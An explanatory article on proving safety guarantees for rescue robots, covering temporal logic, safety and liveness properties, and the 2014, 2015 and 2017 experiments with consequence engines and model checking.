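# Safety guarantees for robots that rescue people when a hazard blocks the way

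## The rescue problem and what it means to prove a guarantee

In the rescue problem, a robot sees a person walking towards a hole in the floor and has to get to them before they fall. In the usual version, it only needs to come close enough that the person stops or turns aside. A rescue is blocked when every route that would reach the person in time passes through a hazard. This happens, for example, when the hole lies between the robot and the person and any way round it would take too long.

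The problem belongs to machine ethics, a field of computer science concerned with building ethical constraints into machines, and it has roots partly in fiction. Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First Law or with the Second, which concerns obedience to orders. The inaction clause makes rescue a duty. A robot that lets someone walk into a hole when it could have stopped them breaks the First Law, even though it would comply with a simple ban on injuring people.

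In theory, Asimov's ranking also determines what the robot should do when a hazard blocks a rescue. The First Law overrides the Third, so the robot goes through the hazard if that would save the person. A stricter requirement is that the robot always save the person and never enter the hazard. This gives the two duties equal priority and is precise enough to test mathematically.

The scene with the hole has become a standard test case. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, groups three related papers around it (with small robots standing in for the humans), and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) still includes a worked example in which a human approaches a hazard. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) reported that they were "not able to verify" that the people never fell, because the hole sometimes came between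 robot and person. This was a refutation, although it sounds like an inconclusive result. Explaining the difference requires some vocabulary.

### Models, traces and three temporal words

A model is a simplified description of the robot, the people and their surroundings that specifies every state they can be in and every possible step between states. Much of the theory comes from Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on programs with several processes running at once. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) lists what such a description needs: a set of states, each assigning a value to every variable; the possible starting states; a relation that defines which states can follow which; and a statement of which steps must eventually occur.

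A strip of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show how this works. The robot starts on square 1, the hole is square 2, and the person starts on square 5. A state is a pair of numbers, the robot's square followed by the person's, so the start is (1,5). At each tick, the person either pauses or walks one square to the left, and the robot can also move one square. A person who falls into the hole stays there. If the hole did not stop the robot, going straight across it would reach the person in time, because the robot would be on square 3 after two ticks and the person needs at least three to reach square 2.

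If the robot follows a rule of behaviour that forbids stepping into the hole, it never leaves square 1, and the model can only ever be in four states: (1,5), (1,4), (1,3) and (1,2).

A trace is one possible history of the model, written as a sequence of states. If the person walks without pausing, the trace is (1,5), (1,4), (1,3), and then (1,2) repeated forever. This repetition is a convention used in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats every history as infinite and repeats the last state of any that has finished. The strip has only four states but infinitely many traces, because the person can pause any number of times. A property is a claim that is true or false of each individual trace, and it holds for the model if it is true of all the model's traces.

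Computer scientists write such claims in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to the field in 1977. It extends ordinary logic with a few operators that describe the order of events in time.

"Always", written □, means "in every state of the trace". The claim □(person not in hole) is false of the trace in which the person walks steadily and true of one in which the person stops at square 4 and never moves again. "Eventually", written ◇, means "in at least one state, now or later". The claim ◇(robot reaches person) is false of every trace of the strip because the robot never moves. The operator sets no time limit, so the claim would be true even if the robot took a billion ticks to arrive.

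The operator "until", written U, joins two conditions. The claim (robot not in hole) U (person reached) is true of a trace if the robot eventually reaches the person and stays out of the hole in every state before that.

### What a failed verification means

Model checking automatically searches all traces of a model to see whether a stated property holds on every one. The search can finish even though there are infinitely many traces, because the number of states is finite and what can happen next depends only on the current state. Once the checker has explored everything that can follow (1,4), it never has to do so again, however long the person took to get there.

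The checker verifies □(robot not in hole) by visiting four states and finding the robot on square 1 in each. The property therefore holds on every trace, however long the person hesitates. When the checker tests □(person not in hole), it reaches the state (1,2) and can print the path that led there. That path is a counterexample, a trace on which the property fails. A counterexample to an "eventually" claim is a path into a loop that the model can repeat forever, since no single state can show that the claim fails. For example, if the person stands on square 5 forever, the state (1,5) keeps repeating and the robot never arrives.

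A complete search of a finite model either proves that the property holds on every trace or finds a counterexample. So if researchers write, after such a search, that they could not verify a property, they have shown that it is false in the model.

A search may also stop before it finishes, which is common with large models. A robot and two people on a floor of 100 by 100 squares have 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 combinations of positions, or a trillion, before the model includes anyone's speed or the robot's own memory. If the checker finds a violation before it runs out of memory, the violation stands, because one bad trace is enough to disprove the property. If it finds none, the property may be true or false, because the checker has established nothing about the states it did not reach. "We could not verify the property" can describe this outcome too, so a reader has to find out whether the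 search finished.

Both a proof and a counterexample are about the model, so somebody has to judge how well the model fits the world. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, noted that his formal method does not establish whether the formal description matches the actual program or whether the formal properties amount to the behaviour people want. He added that nobody can ever formally prove that the hardware matches the design or that the result matches the user's wishes.

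The counterexample on the strip depends on the floor being a single row of squares. If there is a second row and the robot can move diagonally, it can get round the hole to square 3 in two ticks, which is soon enough. The original claim is still false for the single row, but someone would have to measure a given corridor to know whether it resembles the single row or the double one. Proofs also depend on assumptions like this, since any proof about the strip assumes that people walk at most one square per tick.

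### Safety and liveness

For a rescue, it matters whether a property's failure can be observed. In 1977, Lamport informally described a safety property as a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a claim that something must happen. He defined safety formally in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider defined liveness formally in 1985.

Their definitions use finite beginnings of traces. Let P be a property, σ an infinite trace, and σᵢ the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

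σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

In words, whenever a trace violates the property, there is a point in it by which the damage is done, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out. For every finite history α,

there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

With a liveness property, the good thing may still happen however badly things have gone so far. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero on this point: "While there's life there's hope." Henzinger et al. explain it with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary observer that watches the trace one state at a time. The monitor can never reject the claim that a liveness property holds after a finite number of observations.

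The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one that the model could never produce. Lamport (2025) notes in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that someone who knows the program can often tell in advance that an awaited event will never occur, but this knowledge does not affect the classification. For example, anyone who knows the model can see that a robot lying broken at the bottom of the hole will not reach its target. "The robot eventually reaches its target" is still a liveness property, because its class depends only on the sentence itself.

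Safety and liveness call for different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. On the strip, "the robot is on square 1" is an invariant, and it implies that the robot is not in the hole. The method fails for "the person is not in the hole", which is true at the start but becomes false at the step from (1,3) to (1,2). The stronger condition "the person is on square 4 or 5" fails at the step from 4 to 3, and "the person is on square 5" fails at the step from 5 to 4. Trying to prove the guarantee by hand therefore retraces the checker's counterexample backwards. A liveness proof needs a quantity that decreases, such as the number of squares left to the target. If that number keeps falling and cannot fall below zero, the robot must arrive.

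Many properties belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider showed that any property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of traces in which every finite beginning can be continued to satisfy P. S is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L be the set of traces that either satisfy P or lie outside S. A trace then satisfies P exactly when it belongs to both S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the history satisfies P, that continuation lies in L. If none does, every continuation lies outside S and therefore in L.

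The same paper contains a less famous theorem that every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states. Liveness properties that can each be satisfied alone may therefore be impossible to satisfy together. For example, "the robot ends up parked at the door for ever" and "the robot ends up parked at the charger for ever" are both liveness properties, since either could still come true after any finite history, but no trace satisfies both. The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, but this only concerns how a violation would show itself, and there may still be no robot that can satisfy both.

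### Four sentences about the rescue

The definitions sort the sentences that a designer might want to prove as follows.

| Sentence | In symbols | Kind | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the hole | □(robot not in hole) | Safety | In the state where the robot is in the hole |
| The person never enters the hole | □(person not in hole) | Safety | In the state where the person is in the hole |
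| The robot eventually reaches its target | ◇(robot at target) | Liveness | Never, after any finite number of steps |
| The robot reaches the person within k steps of the danger arising | □(danger arises ⇒ person reached within k steps) | Safety | When k steps have gone by without the robot reaching the person |

The deadline sentence is a safety property even though it requires something good to happen. If the robot has not reached the person within k steps of the danger arising, it has violated the property, and arriving later does not change that. Without "within k steps", the sentence would be a liveness property, because the robot might always arrive later.

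Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a time limit has many of the characteristics of safety, because time does not stop and the deadline always comes. On the strip, the danger exists from the start and k is 2, because on the third tick the person may already be in the hole.

In Lamport's theory, repeating a state in a trace must not change whether a property is true of the trace, and a claim about the number of steps fails that condition. Adding a clock or a counter to the state fixes this. The deadline sentence then becomes an ordinary "always" claim that the counter never passes k while the person is unreached. A checker can test it one state at a time, as it does for the hole. By Lamport's account, any safety property turns into a claim of this form once the model has enough extra variables.

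A designer who proves only the version with "eventually" has proved rather little about a rescue. Lamport wrote in 1977 that for real programs it is not enough to show that something must happen at some time; one wants it to happen within a reasonable time. *From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some number of steps that I haven't worked out", but the logic doesn't guarantee that such a number exists. This loose reading may do little harm for a server that answers requests, but whether a robot saves a person three squares from a hole depends on how many steps it takes.

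Some natural requirements, such as "no hazard until the person is reached", combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider use sentences with "until" as their first example of a property that belongs to neither class. The safety part is that the robot does not enter the hazard before it has reached the person. The liveness part is that the robot eventually reaches the person. On the strip, the robot with the ban on the hole satisfies the safety part but fails the liveness part on every trace. Without the ban, a robot that walks straight at the person violates the safety part at the first tick. If the hole doesn't stop it and the person keeps walking, it reaches the person at the second tick, which satisfies the liveness part.

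A checker can test the safety part with an extra yes-or-no variable that records whether the robot has reached the person yet. The claim becomes that the robot is never in the hazard while this variable is "no". Lamport treats a claim of the same form, that a variable must equal 1 before it can equal 2, by adding a second variable that records whether the first has equalled 1 yet.

The "until" sentence also allows a failed rescue. In the trace (1,5), (1,4), (1,3), (1,2), (2,2), the person walks into the hole, and then the robot climbs in after them. If reaching the person means standing on the same square, this trace satisfies the requirement, because the robot stayed out of the hazard in every state before it reached the person. The sentence doesn't require the person to stay safe until then, and it sets no deadline. A designer who wants a rescue has to add a separate requirement that the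 person never enters the hole.

### Why standing still is not safe

Protecting the person is therefore a safety property, formally the same kind of property as keeping the robot out of the hole. This can mislead because, as Lamport puts it, "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties." He recommends checking liveness as well, partly to catch models in which a mistake prevents anything from happening. Doing nothing satisfies most safety properties because the bad events they rule out are usually the program's own actions, such as moving the robot into the hole.

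Standing still does not keep the person safe, because the person moves independently of the robot. On the strip, a motionless robot satisfies □(robot not in hole) on every trace, but □(person not in hole) fails at the third tick if the person keeps walking. This is the logical counterpart of Asimov's inaction clause. Although the property has the form "this never happens", the robot must act by a deadline to secure it. On the strip, arriving within two ticks is enough if the person stops as soon as the robot reaches them.

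The usual assumptions about activity don't supply that deadline. To prove liveness, Lamport had to exclude executions in which a process freezes, so he required every process that hasn't halted to move infinitely often. He noted that the frozen executions make no difference to safety properties. Excluding them doesn't help in the rescue either, because a robot that sits idle for four ticks and is active ever after meets the requirement but arrives too late.

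A proof of rescue needs a bound on relative speed. The 1977 paper shows this for computer processes, where a bound on the ratio of their execution speeds makes it possible to put a time limit on "eventually". For a robot and a pedestrian, the equivalent would be a maximum speed for the pedestrian and a maximum reaction time for the robot. The proof doesn't apply if the pedestrian runs faster than the model allows.

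It is also not enough to show that rescue always remains possible. Lamport discusses a weaker notion of liveness, due to Robert Keller, under which a condition only has to remain possible, and he points out that a process could satisfy this and still wait forever. Similarly, a robot with a clear path to a person who hesitates at the edge might never fetch them, even though it could do so at every tick.

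A model checker tests one controller at a time, so the counterexample on the strip rules out only the controller with the ban on the hole. Showing that no controller would work takes a further argument, which is short here. From square 1 the robot can stay where it is or step onto square 2. If it steps onto square 2, it has entered the hole, and if it never does, a person who keeps walking falls at the third tick. No rule for the robot therefore guarantees both safety properties, although each is easy to satisfy on some trace and the first is easy to satisfy on all traces.

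## Rescues that failed although the route was open: trials of 2014 and 2017

On the five-square strip, the robot fails because its only way to the person leads through the hole. Two sets of trials give reasons to doubt that a designer could promise a rescue even where the route is clear. In 2014, a small wheeled robot let two stand-ins for people reach a hole in many runs, although it had time to stop one of them. In 2017, a simulated robot failed to save one of two people in its care, and in another run it tried to stop someone who was in no danger.

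### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) reported the earlier trials in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The trials used e-pucks, which are miniature two-wheeled robots. One robot, called A after Asimov, carried a consequence engine, which simulates each available action, scores the predicted harm and keeps the least harmful actions. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H drove straight ahead and steered round obstacles that its infrared sensors detected, but it could not detect the hazard, a square hole of 60 by 60 centimetres that existed only in software. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the experimenters gave A the hole's position in advance.

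The engine is a simulator inside a robot. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) says that it contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's control program. In the 2014 trials, each cycle began with a tracking system supplying the current positions and headings of A and H. The engine loaded these into the simulator, then simulated ten seconds of each action on its list in turn, predicting what would happen to both robots. It scored the outcomes and passed the results to the controller that drove A. A new cycle began every half second.

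The simulator's speed limited how many actions the engine could try. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have reduced the number to 15. Each action was a drive to one of 30 points, which the experimenters had laid out in a six-by-five grid around the hole and A's goal. Some points were inside the hole.

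Winfield and his co-authors explain the scoring with a simpler case that has only four actions. The hole is straight ahead of the robot, and a person is approaching the hole from the robot's right. The scores measure danger, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Falling into the hole scores 10, and a low-speed collision scores 4 because it is unsafe but probably not serious. The last column below adds the two scores.

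| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot then selects an action using an if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot keeps to the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here only "ahead right" brings the person's score below 10, so the robot drives into the person's path and accepts a collision it would normally avoid.

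Under this rule, actions count as equally safe even when the person is doomed whichever one the robot takes. In a blocked rescue where the hole would stop the robot, every action scores 10 for the person, so the first condition holds and the robot protects itself.

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, a lecture he published as a blog post, Winfield (2025) describes "ahead right" as both the least unsafe action for the person and the action with the lowest combined score. Both descriptions fit this table, but they can differ when a rescue endangers the robot. Suppose one action would save the person, with a score of 4, but leave the robot in the hole, with a score of 10, for a total of 14. Under the if-then rule, the robot would choose this action because only the person's score counts, as Asimov's ranking requires. If the rule added the scores instead, the robot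 would stand still, for a total of 10.

The robots in the arena used a different calculation again. For 30 actions the experimenters needed a formula, and they chose potential functions, which assign every point on the floor a number for how desirable it is to be there. One function drew A towards its goal. A second, stronger one drew A towards any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger, and it was zero the rest of the time. The engine added these functions together at each grid point and also took account of the predicted danger to every robot. Dennis and colleagues, who rebuilt the engine for their 2015 study, describe the result as a weighted sum of four terms, which one can write as

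score = w₁ × (closeness to goal) + w₂ × (danger to robot) + w₃ × (danger to people) + w₄ × (closeness to people),

where the two danger terms count against an action. The robot took the action with the highest score.

A weighted sum can in principle trade a person's safety for progress towards the goal, which the if-then rule never does. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights prevent this, and that the 2014 implementation used them. But when two people are in equal danger at equal distances, the two rescues get the same score however these four terms are weighted.

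### One stand-in, then two

In the first trial, A was alone. The experimenters placed its goal directly across the hole from it, and A went round the hole every time.

The second trial added H, which started out pointing at the hole, and A diverted it in every run. In the run the paper shows in detail, the engine detected the danger to H after 4.0 seconds, and A left its course and intercepted H 1.6 seconds later. H's own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal.

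This is a good result, but unlike a completed model check, the runs cover only a sample of the possible traces. The paper reports "a number of experiments" without giving the number. Even 33 successes out of 33 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 9% at 95% confidence. H was also an easy robot to save, because it drove nearly straight and reliably turned aside when something came close, while a person looking at a phone might do neither.

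For the third trial, the experimenters added another stand-in, H2. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole, both facing it, while A's start and goal stayed the same. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

*New Scientist*, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, reported that both "humans" fell into the hole in 14 out of 33 trials. This agrees with the paper, because if A rescued at least one stand-in in 19 of the 33 runs (58%), it rescued neither in the other 14. Winfield wrote in a blog post at the time that A rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

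The hole did not block A in those 14 runs. Winfield wrote in the same post that there was "clearly time to rescue one", and in his 2025 lecture he describes a filmed run in which A could easily have reached H2 but both stand-ins ended up in the hole. No one could have guaranteed that A would save both, but A was physically able to meet a guarantee of always saving at least one. It saved neither in 42% of runs.

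### Dithering

Winfield calls the cause dithering. A would start towards one stand-in, turn towards the other, and run out of time to save either. The engine kept no record of its earlier choices. Winfield told the engineering magazine Create Digital that the engine recalculated the consequences of its 30 or so possible actions "from scratch" every half second, so its choice could change each time.

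In the failed run that the paper illustrates, the engine had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A had missed its chance. Those 4.8 seconds cover about nine engine cycles and are three times as long as A needed to intercept H in the illustrated run with one stand-in. A loses time whenever it changes direction. It could travel at most a metre in ten seconds, and the stand-ins 70 centimetres. If A drives towards H for one second and then turns back, it needs another second to return to where it was, even if turning takes no time. Meanwhile, H2 has come 14 centimetres closer to the hole.

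It is less clear why the tie lasted. As A drives towards H, it gets closer to H, which might be expected to break the tie after a cycle or two. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, writes that continuous re-evaluation explains the behaviour "in part" and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The same changes of direction occurred in later trials with humanoid robots. Winfield and colleagues described the pull towards a robot in danger but gave no formula for it, so a reader can't calculate whether it grew strongly enough to break the tie as A approached.

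The successes in the third trial were largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger before the other, and A was already on its way when the engine detected the second. After the first rescue, the situation was the same as in the second trial, and in three runs A had just enough time left to rescue the other stand-in. The experimenters had tried to make the two dangers equal, and they attribute the 58% success rate to noise that made them unequal. If they are right, a more precise experiment would have produced more failures.

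The robot needs to keep updating its predictions but hold on to its target until that rescue has either succeeded or become impossible. Running the engine less often would be a poor remedy, because the engine predicts that H will continue in a straight line at its current speed, which a real e-puck doesn't quite do. Frequent updates correct this error as A approaches, and without them A might miss H.

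Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2, but deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but a rule that the robot should stick with its choice favours neither, and the choice itself could be random. A reader's comment under Winfield's 2014 post quotes a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* that describes this solution: a robot that finds two outcomes exactly equally bad picks one at random and then sticks with it. Sticking with the choice is as important as making it, since a robot that tossed a new coin every half second would dither as badly as A did.

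### When the other party reacts

The straight-line prediction worked well for H because H did not react to A until they nearly touched. Winfield's 2018 paper describes another experiment, in which two robots, both with consequence engines, approached each other and tried to pass. Each predicted that the other would keep moving as before. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, normally because one of them turned first. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment into each other's path and did a short "dance", like two pedestrians in a corridor, before they got past.

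Nobody was in danger in that experiment, and the robots resolved the problem within moments. Beside a hole, there may be no time to resolve it. People also react to robots that approach them at speed. Someone who sidesteps the rescuer could step towards the hole, and an engine that assumes people walk in straight lines will detect the change only after it happens.

### A grid with lava

In 2017, a group of master's students at the University of Bergen and their supervisor simulated a robot and a person on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which were lava (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*). In every round the person moved first, then the robot, and each could go one tile horizontally or vertically. The robot was no faster than the person, so it could not catch up with someone walking away and had to cut them off.

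To program the First Law, the students had to define its terms. They took "injure" to mean moving onto a tile that a human occupies, "allowing a human to come to harm" to mean letting the human move onto a dangerous tile, and "inaction" to mean not trying to stop the human. The robot's route planner avoided lava altogether, so the robot never had to choose between its own survival and the person's.

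The robot did not know where the person was going, so it had to judge the danger from the direction they were facing and their distance from the nearest lava, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Because nobody could move diagonally, a person could reach lava along a zigzag path while facing it only briefly or not at all. The program therefore could not rely on direction alone and also needed a danger threshold, a distance from the lava at which the person counted as being in danger.

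In the first scenario, which had one person, low danger began six tiles from the lava and high danger began at four. The robot responded at low danger. In the illustrated run, it left its route after the person had made four moves, got in the person's way, and later continued to its goal.

The second scenario had two people on a smaller grid, modelled on the one that Dennis and colleagues had used in 2015. A person one tile from the lava was in high danger, and a person two tiles away was in low danger. The robot went first to whoever was in high danger. If both were in equal danger, it chose whoever was last on the program's list. This tie-breaker is arbitrary, but A had lacked one. The robot still failed to save the second person in the run that the paper illustrates.

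Such thresholds seem to leave the robot little time. Suppose the robot can save someone only by standing on the next tile of their path. Since it never enters lava, the last useful tile is the one just before the lava. If the person walks straight at the lava and the robot first reacts when they are d tiles away, it has d − 1 moves to reach that tile before they do. A threshold of six tiles gives it five moves. A threshold of two gives it one, so if two people are walking at the lava from two tiles away, the robot can usually get in front of only one.

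At a distance of one tile, the robot has no moves, because the only tile ahead of the person is lava. Late detection has then blocked a rescue that was open. Under the same assumption, the priority rule in the second scenario is bad, because it sends the robot first to a person it can no longer help. Alvarez and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, a robot that would stand on the lava to stop someone from crossing it and would be destroyed after a time.

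The 2014 engine also had a threshold, though not a deliberate one. It simulated ten seconds, in which H could travel 70 centimetres, so it could not detect a danger to H from farther away than that. This was enough for one stand-in. A faster walker would have needed a longer simulation, and the engine would have had to try fewer actions.

### False alarms

A wider threshold can make the robot intervene unnecessarily. In a variation on the first scenario, the students reduced the lava to two tiles and moved the person's goal two tiles north, so that the person's path ran close to the lava but never crossed it. The robot treated the person as being in danger and tried to stop them from reaching a safe destination.

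Alvarez and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which a low threshold makes the robot more likely to recognise a danger too late and a high one makes it more likely to interfere with people who are fine. No setting removes both errors as long as a person heading for the lava looks the same as one heading past it when the robot has to act. Better sensors would not entirely solve this, since someone who means to take the safe path can still change their mind.

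They see the false alarm as a defect in Asimov's laws as well as in their program. Stopping someone from getting where they want to go breaks none of the Three Laws, because the laws don't mention autonomy. A robot could even confine its owners to the house to keep them safe. Adding the Second Law, on obedience, would not help. If the person ordered the robot to stop, the robot would still calculate that they were in danger, and the First Law would override the order.

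One remedy is to let the person tell the robot that they have seen the hazard. In some of the Bristol experiments that Winfield describes, the robot could call out "danger!" If the stand-in answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene. This keeps the robot from interfering with people who know what they are doing, but it also makes the robot trust anyone who only thinks they do. The exchange takes time, as does a remedy that Alvarez and colleagues propose, in which the robot watches the person for a while before interfering. On their grid, every round spent watching someone walk toward the lava uses up one of the robot's d − 1 moves.

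### Trying and failing

Alvarez and colleagues end by asking whether a robot that tries to obey the First Law and fails has broken it, and how much effort should count as enough.

One answer is already in their program, which defines inaction as not attempting to stop the human. By that definition, a robot that sets out to stop someone but arrives too late has complied with the inaction clause. A also complied in the 14 runs in which both stand-ins reached the hole, because it kept setting off towards one or the other.

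This seems too lenient, but it is hard to say what a stricter standard of effort would be. A single step towards the person can't be enough, because then a token movement would fulfil the duty. Requiring the best available action at every moment isn't enough either. A met that requirement by its own scoring, taking the highest-scoring action every half second, and in 14 runs it saved nobody. Any useful standard therefore has to apply to the whole course of action.

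The other possibility is to judge the robot by the outcome, so that it breaks the law whenever the person comes to harm, however hard it tried to prevent it. The property "the person never enters the hole" is a test of this kind. Alvarez and colleagues argue that no robot can meet this standard among people who are free to change their plans. A robot that can predict a person's path only with some probability cannot guarantee a rescue. A probable rescue may be good enough for utilitarianism, which can weigh likely results, but the First Law as Asimov wrote it has no exceptions.

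A guarantee that promises a rescue only under stated conditions must require more than a safe path to the person. In the 2014 trials, robot A had a safe path to at least one of the two stand-ins and time to take it, but reached neither because nothing made it keep to its choice. A proof would have to establish that the controller stays with a rescue it can complete. It would also have to assume that the robot detects the danger early enough for its speed and that people move as the robot predicts. If any of these conditions fails, the person can come to harm even with no hazard between them and the robot.

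## A five-by-five grid in which the hole lies between robot and person

Dennis and colleagues modelled the 2014 trials as a small computer program so that they could prove properties of it. The robot in the program never dithers, but the hole sometimes lies between it and the person.

The Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014) is a development log that combines code records with daily summaries. It begins with Louise Dennis's first code on 24 September 2014. Six days later she was calculating how likely each person was to fall. When a workshop accepted the paper that November, Dennis and colleagues described the work as "only preliminary". The model is crude, but it is small enough that a reader can work out most of its behaviour by hand.

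### The grid

The floor is a grid of five by five squares with the hole in the middle. The robot and two people, person 1 and person 2, start in the same column along one side, and the robot has a goal on the opposite side. At each time step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole and otherwise pauses. People stop walking if the robot collides with them. The robot can move to any square in a single time step, but it has to travel in a straight line.

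Dennis and her co-authors could not copy the real arena faithfully, because a model checker needs a finite number of states and the physical world has potentially infinitely many.

In (column, row) coordinates, each running from 0 to 4, the hole is at (2,2) and, according to the log, the goal is at (4,2). The calculations below assume that the robot starts at (0,2), which fits everything the researchers report about its movements.

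### How the robot chooses a move

For each square the robot might move to, the program draws a line from the robot's current square and uses a "super-cover" line algorithm to list every square the line crosses or touches at a corner. The consequence engine predicts that the robot will fall into the hole if the hole is on the list, and that it will collide with any person on the list. In this model, the robot rescues a person by colliding with them.

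The prediction for people is simpler. The robot assumes that anyone standing next to the hole is about to fall, although they have an even chance of pausing. This pessimism is sensible because a robot that waited to see whether the person paused would often be too late.

The engine then discards the worse moves, giving people priority over the robot. If several moves remain, the program takes the one that ends closest to the goal. Because closeness to the goal only breaks ties, it can never outweigh a person's safety, as it could in a badly weighted sum.

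At the start nobody has moved, so the engine detects no danger to anyone, and the robot moves as close to its goal, (4,2), as it safely can. The straight lines to the goal and to the squares on either side of it, (4,1) and (4,3), cross the hole, and the lines to (3,1) and (3,3) touch its corners. The nearest squares to the goal with a clear line are the far corners, (4,0) and (4,4). Dennis and colleagues report that the robot's first move was always to a far corner. From there it has a clear line along the edge to the goal, so if nobody needs rescuing it arrives on its second move.

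### What the checker proved and what it refuted

To check the program, they used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) describes it as an extension of NASA's Java PathFinder that proves temporal-logic properties of agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. AJPF works on the program itself, so nobody has to write a separate description and hope it matches. When the program can continue in several ways, for example because a person may walk or pause, AJPF explores each one. For this to work, the simulated floor and the people on it also had to be written in Java.

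AJPF verified the liveness property that the robot always reaches its target, but the safety property that the people never fall was false.

Unlike the robot on the five-square strip, this one always arrives, but a person may fall while it is on its way. The "target" in the verified claim is the goal square, which is fixed and two moves away. To keep the people safe, the robot has to be in the right place when one of them gets into danger, and the liveness proof does not cover where it is then.

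The proof of arrival also covers only the time until the robot achieves its goal. According to the log, the robot's program then stops, so the robot will not rescue anyone who is still walking towards the hole.

### The counterexample

Suppose the robot has made its first move, to the corner (4,0), and person 2 has set off towards the hole from the other side of the grid. The table shows which of the eight squares around the hole the robot can reach from that corner in one move without touching the hole.

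| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | | | | | Robot |
| Row 1 | | reachable | reachable | reachable | |
| Row 2 | Robot's start | blocked | Hole | reachable | Goal |
| Row 3 | | blocked | blocked | reachable | |
| Row 4 | | | | | |

If person 2 is now at (1,3), the line from the robot to the person is a diagonal through (3,1) and the hole at (2,2). The lines to (1,2) and (2,3) only clip the hole near their ends, but under the program's rule the robot still falls in.

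In an example from Dennis and colleagues, person 2 will fall into the hole at their next step, and the robot cannot reach them in a straight line without falling in first. Asimov's ranking of the laws does not help, because if the robot goes, both it and the person end up in the hole.

Every available move therefore has the same predicted result for person 2, so the engine keeps the moves that are best for person 1 and then for the robot. If person 1 is in no danger, the robot goes on to its goal. Person 2 may still happen to pause, but a trace on which they keep walking is a counterexample.

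The researchers knew about this early on. In the entry for 30 September, Dennis noted that if the second person moved towards the hole in the first step, the robot had already put the hole between itself and that person. She wondered whether to change the scenario to prevent this, but the researchers kept it and changed what they were trying to prove.

### A guarantee with conditions

It is reasonable to require a robot to save people only when it can reach them. To state this requirement, Dennis and colleagues made the simulated environment also supply the robot with whether each person was in danger and whether there was a safe path to them. They added these facts so that AJPF, whose property language can refer to an agent's beliefs, could check claims about them. The robot did not use them to make decisions.

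AJPF then proved a guarantee for each person. It is intended to mean that whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never later believe that the person has fallen into the hole.

On the grid, the robot's beliefs match the facts because it receives accurate information about its surroundings. A physical robot with a broken camera might satisfy the same guarantee by failing to notice that the person had fallen.

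The formula in the paper, for person 1, is

□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)),

where B(r, p) means that robot r believes p. The position of the outer bracket matters a great deal. By the usual convention, □ applies only to the bracket immediately after it, so the formula as printed has this structure:

(□(danger ∧ path)) → □¬fallen.

In words, if the person is in danger and has a safe path to them at *every* moment of the trace, then they never fall. The intended claim needs a different bracketing:

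□((danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen).

In words, whenever the person is in danger and a safe path to them exists, they do not fall then or later.

The two bracketings give different results for a robot that never leaves its starting square. Person 1 starts away from the hole, walks up to it while the robot has a safe path to them, and falls in. The robot should fail, and under the intended bracketing it does, because the person was in danger while a safe path existed and then fell. Under the printed bracketing it passes. The person was not in danger at the start, and therefore not at every moment, so the formula holds whatever the robot does.

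The printed version is true of every possible robot on this grid. The researchers explain that people must make at least one move before the robot can tell they are in danger. So the robot never believes they are in danger at the start of a trace, and the "if" part is always false.

This is probably only a slip in the notation, since the paper's explanation in words begins "it is always the case that if", which fits the intended version. But the two versions differ so much that it matters which one AJPF checked. A patient reader could find out, because Dennis lists the study's programs among those still included in the 2024 release of the software, although the manual does not document them.

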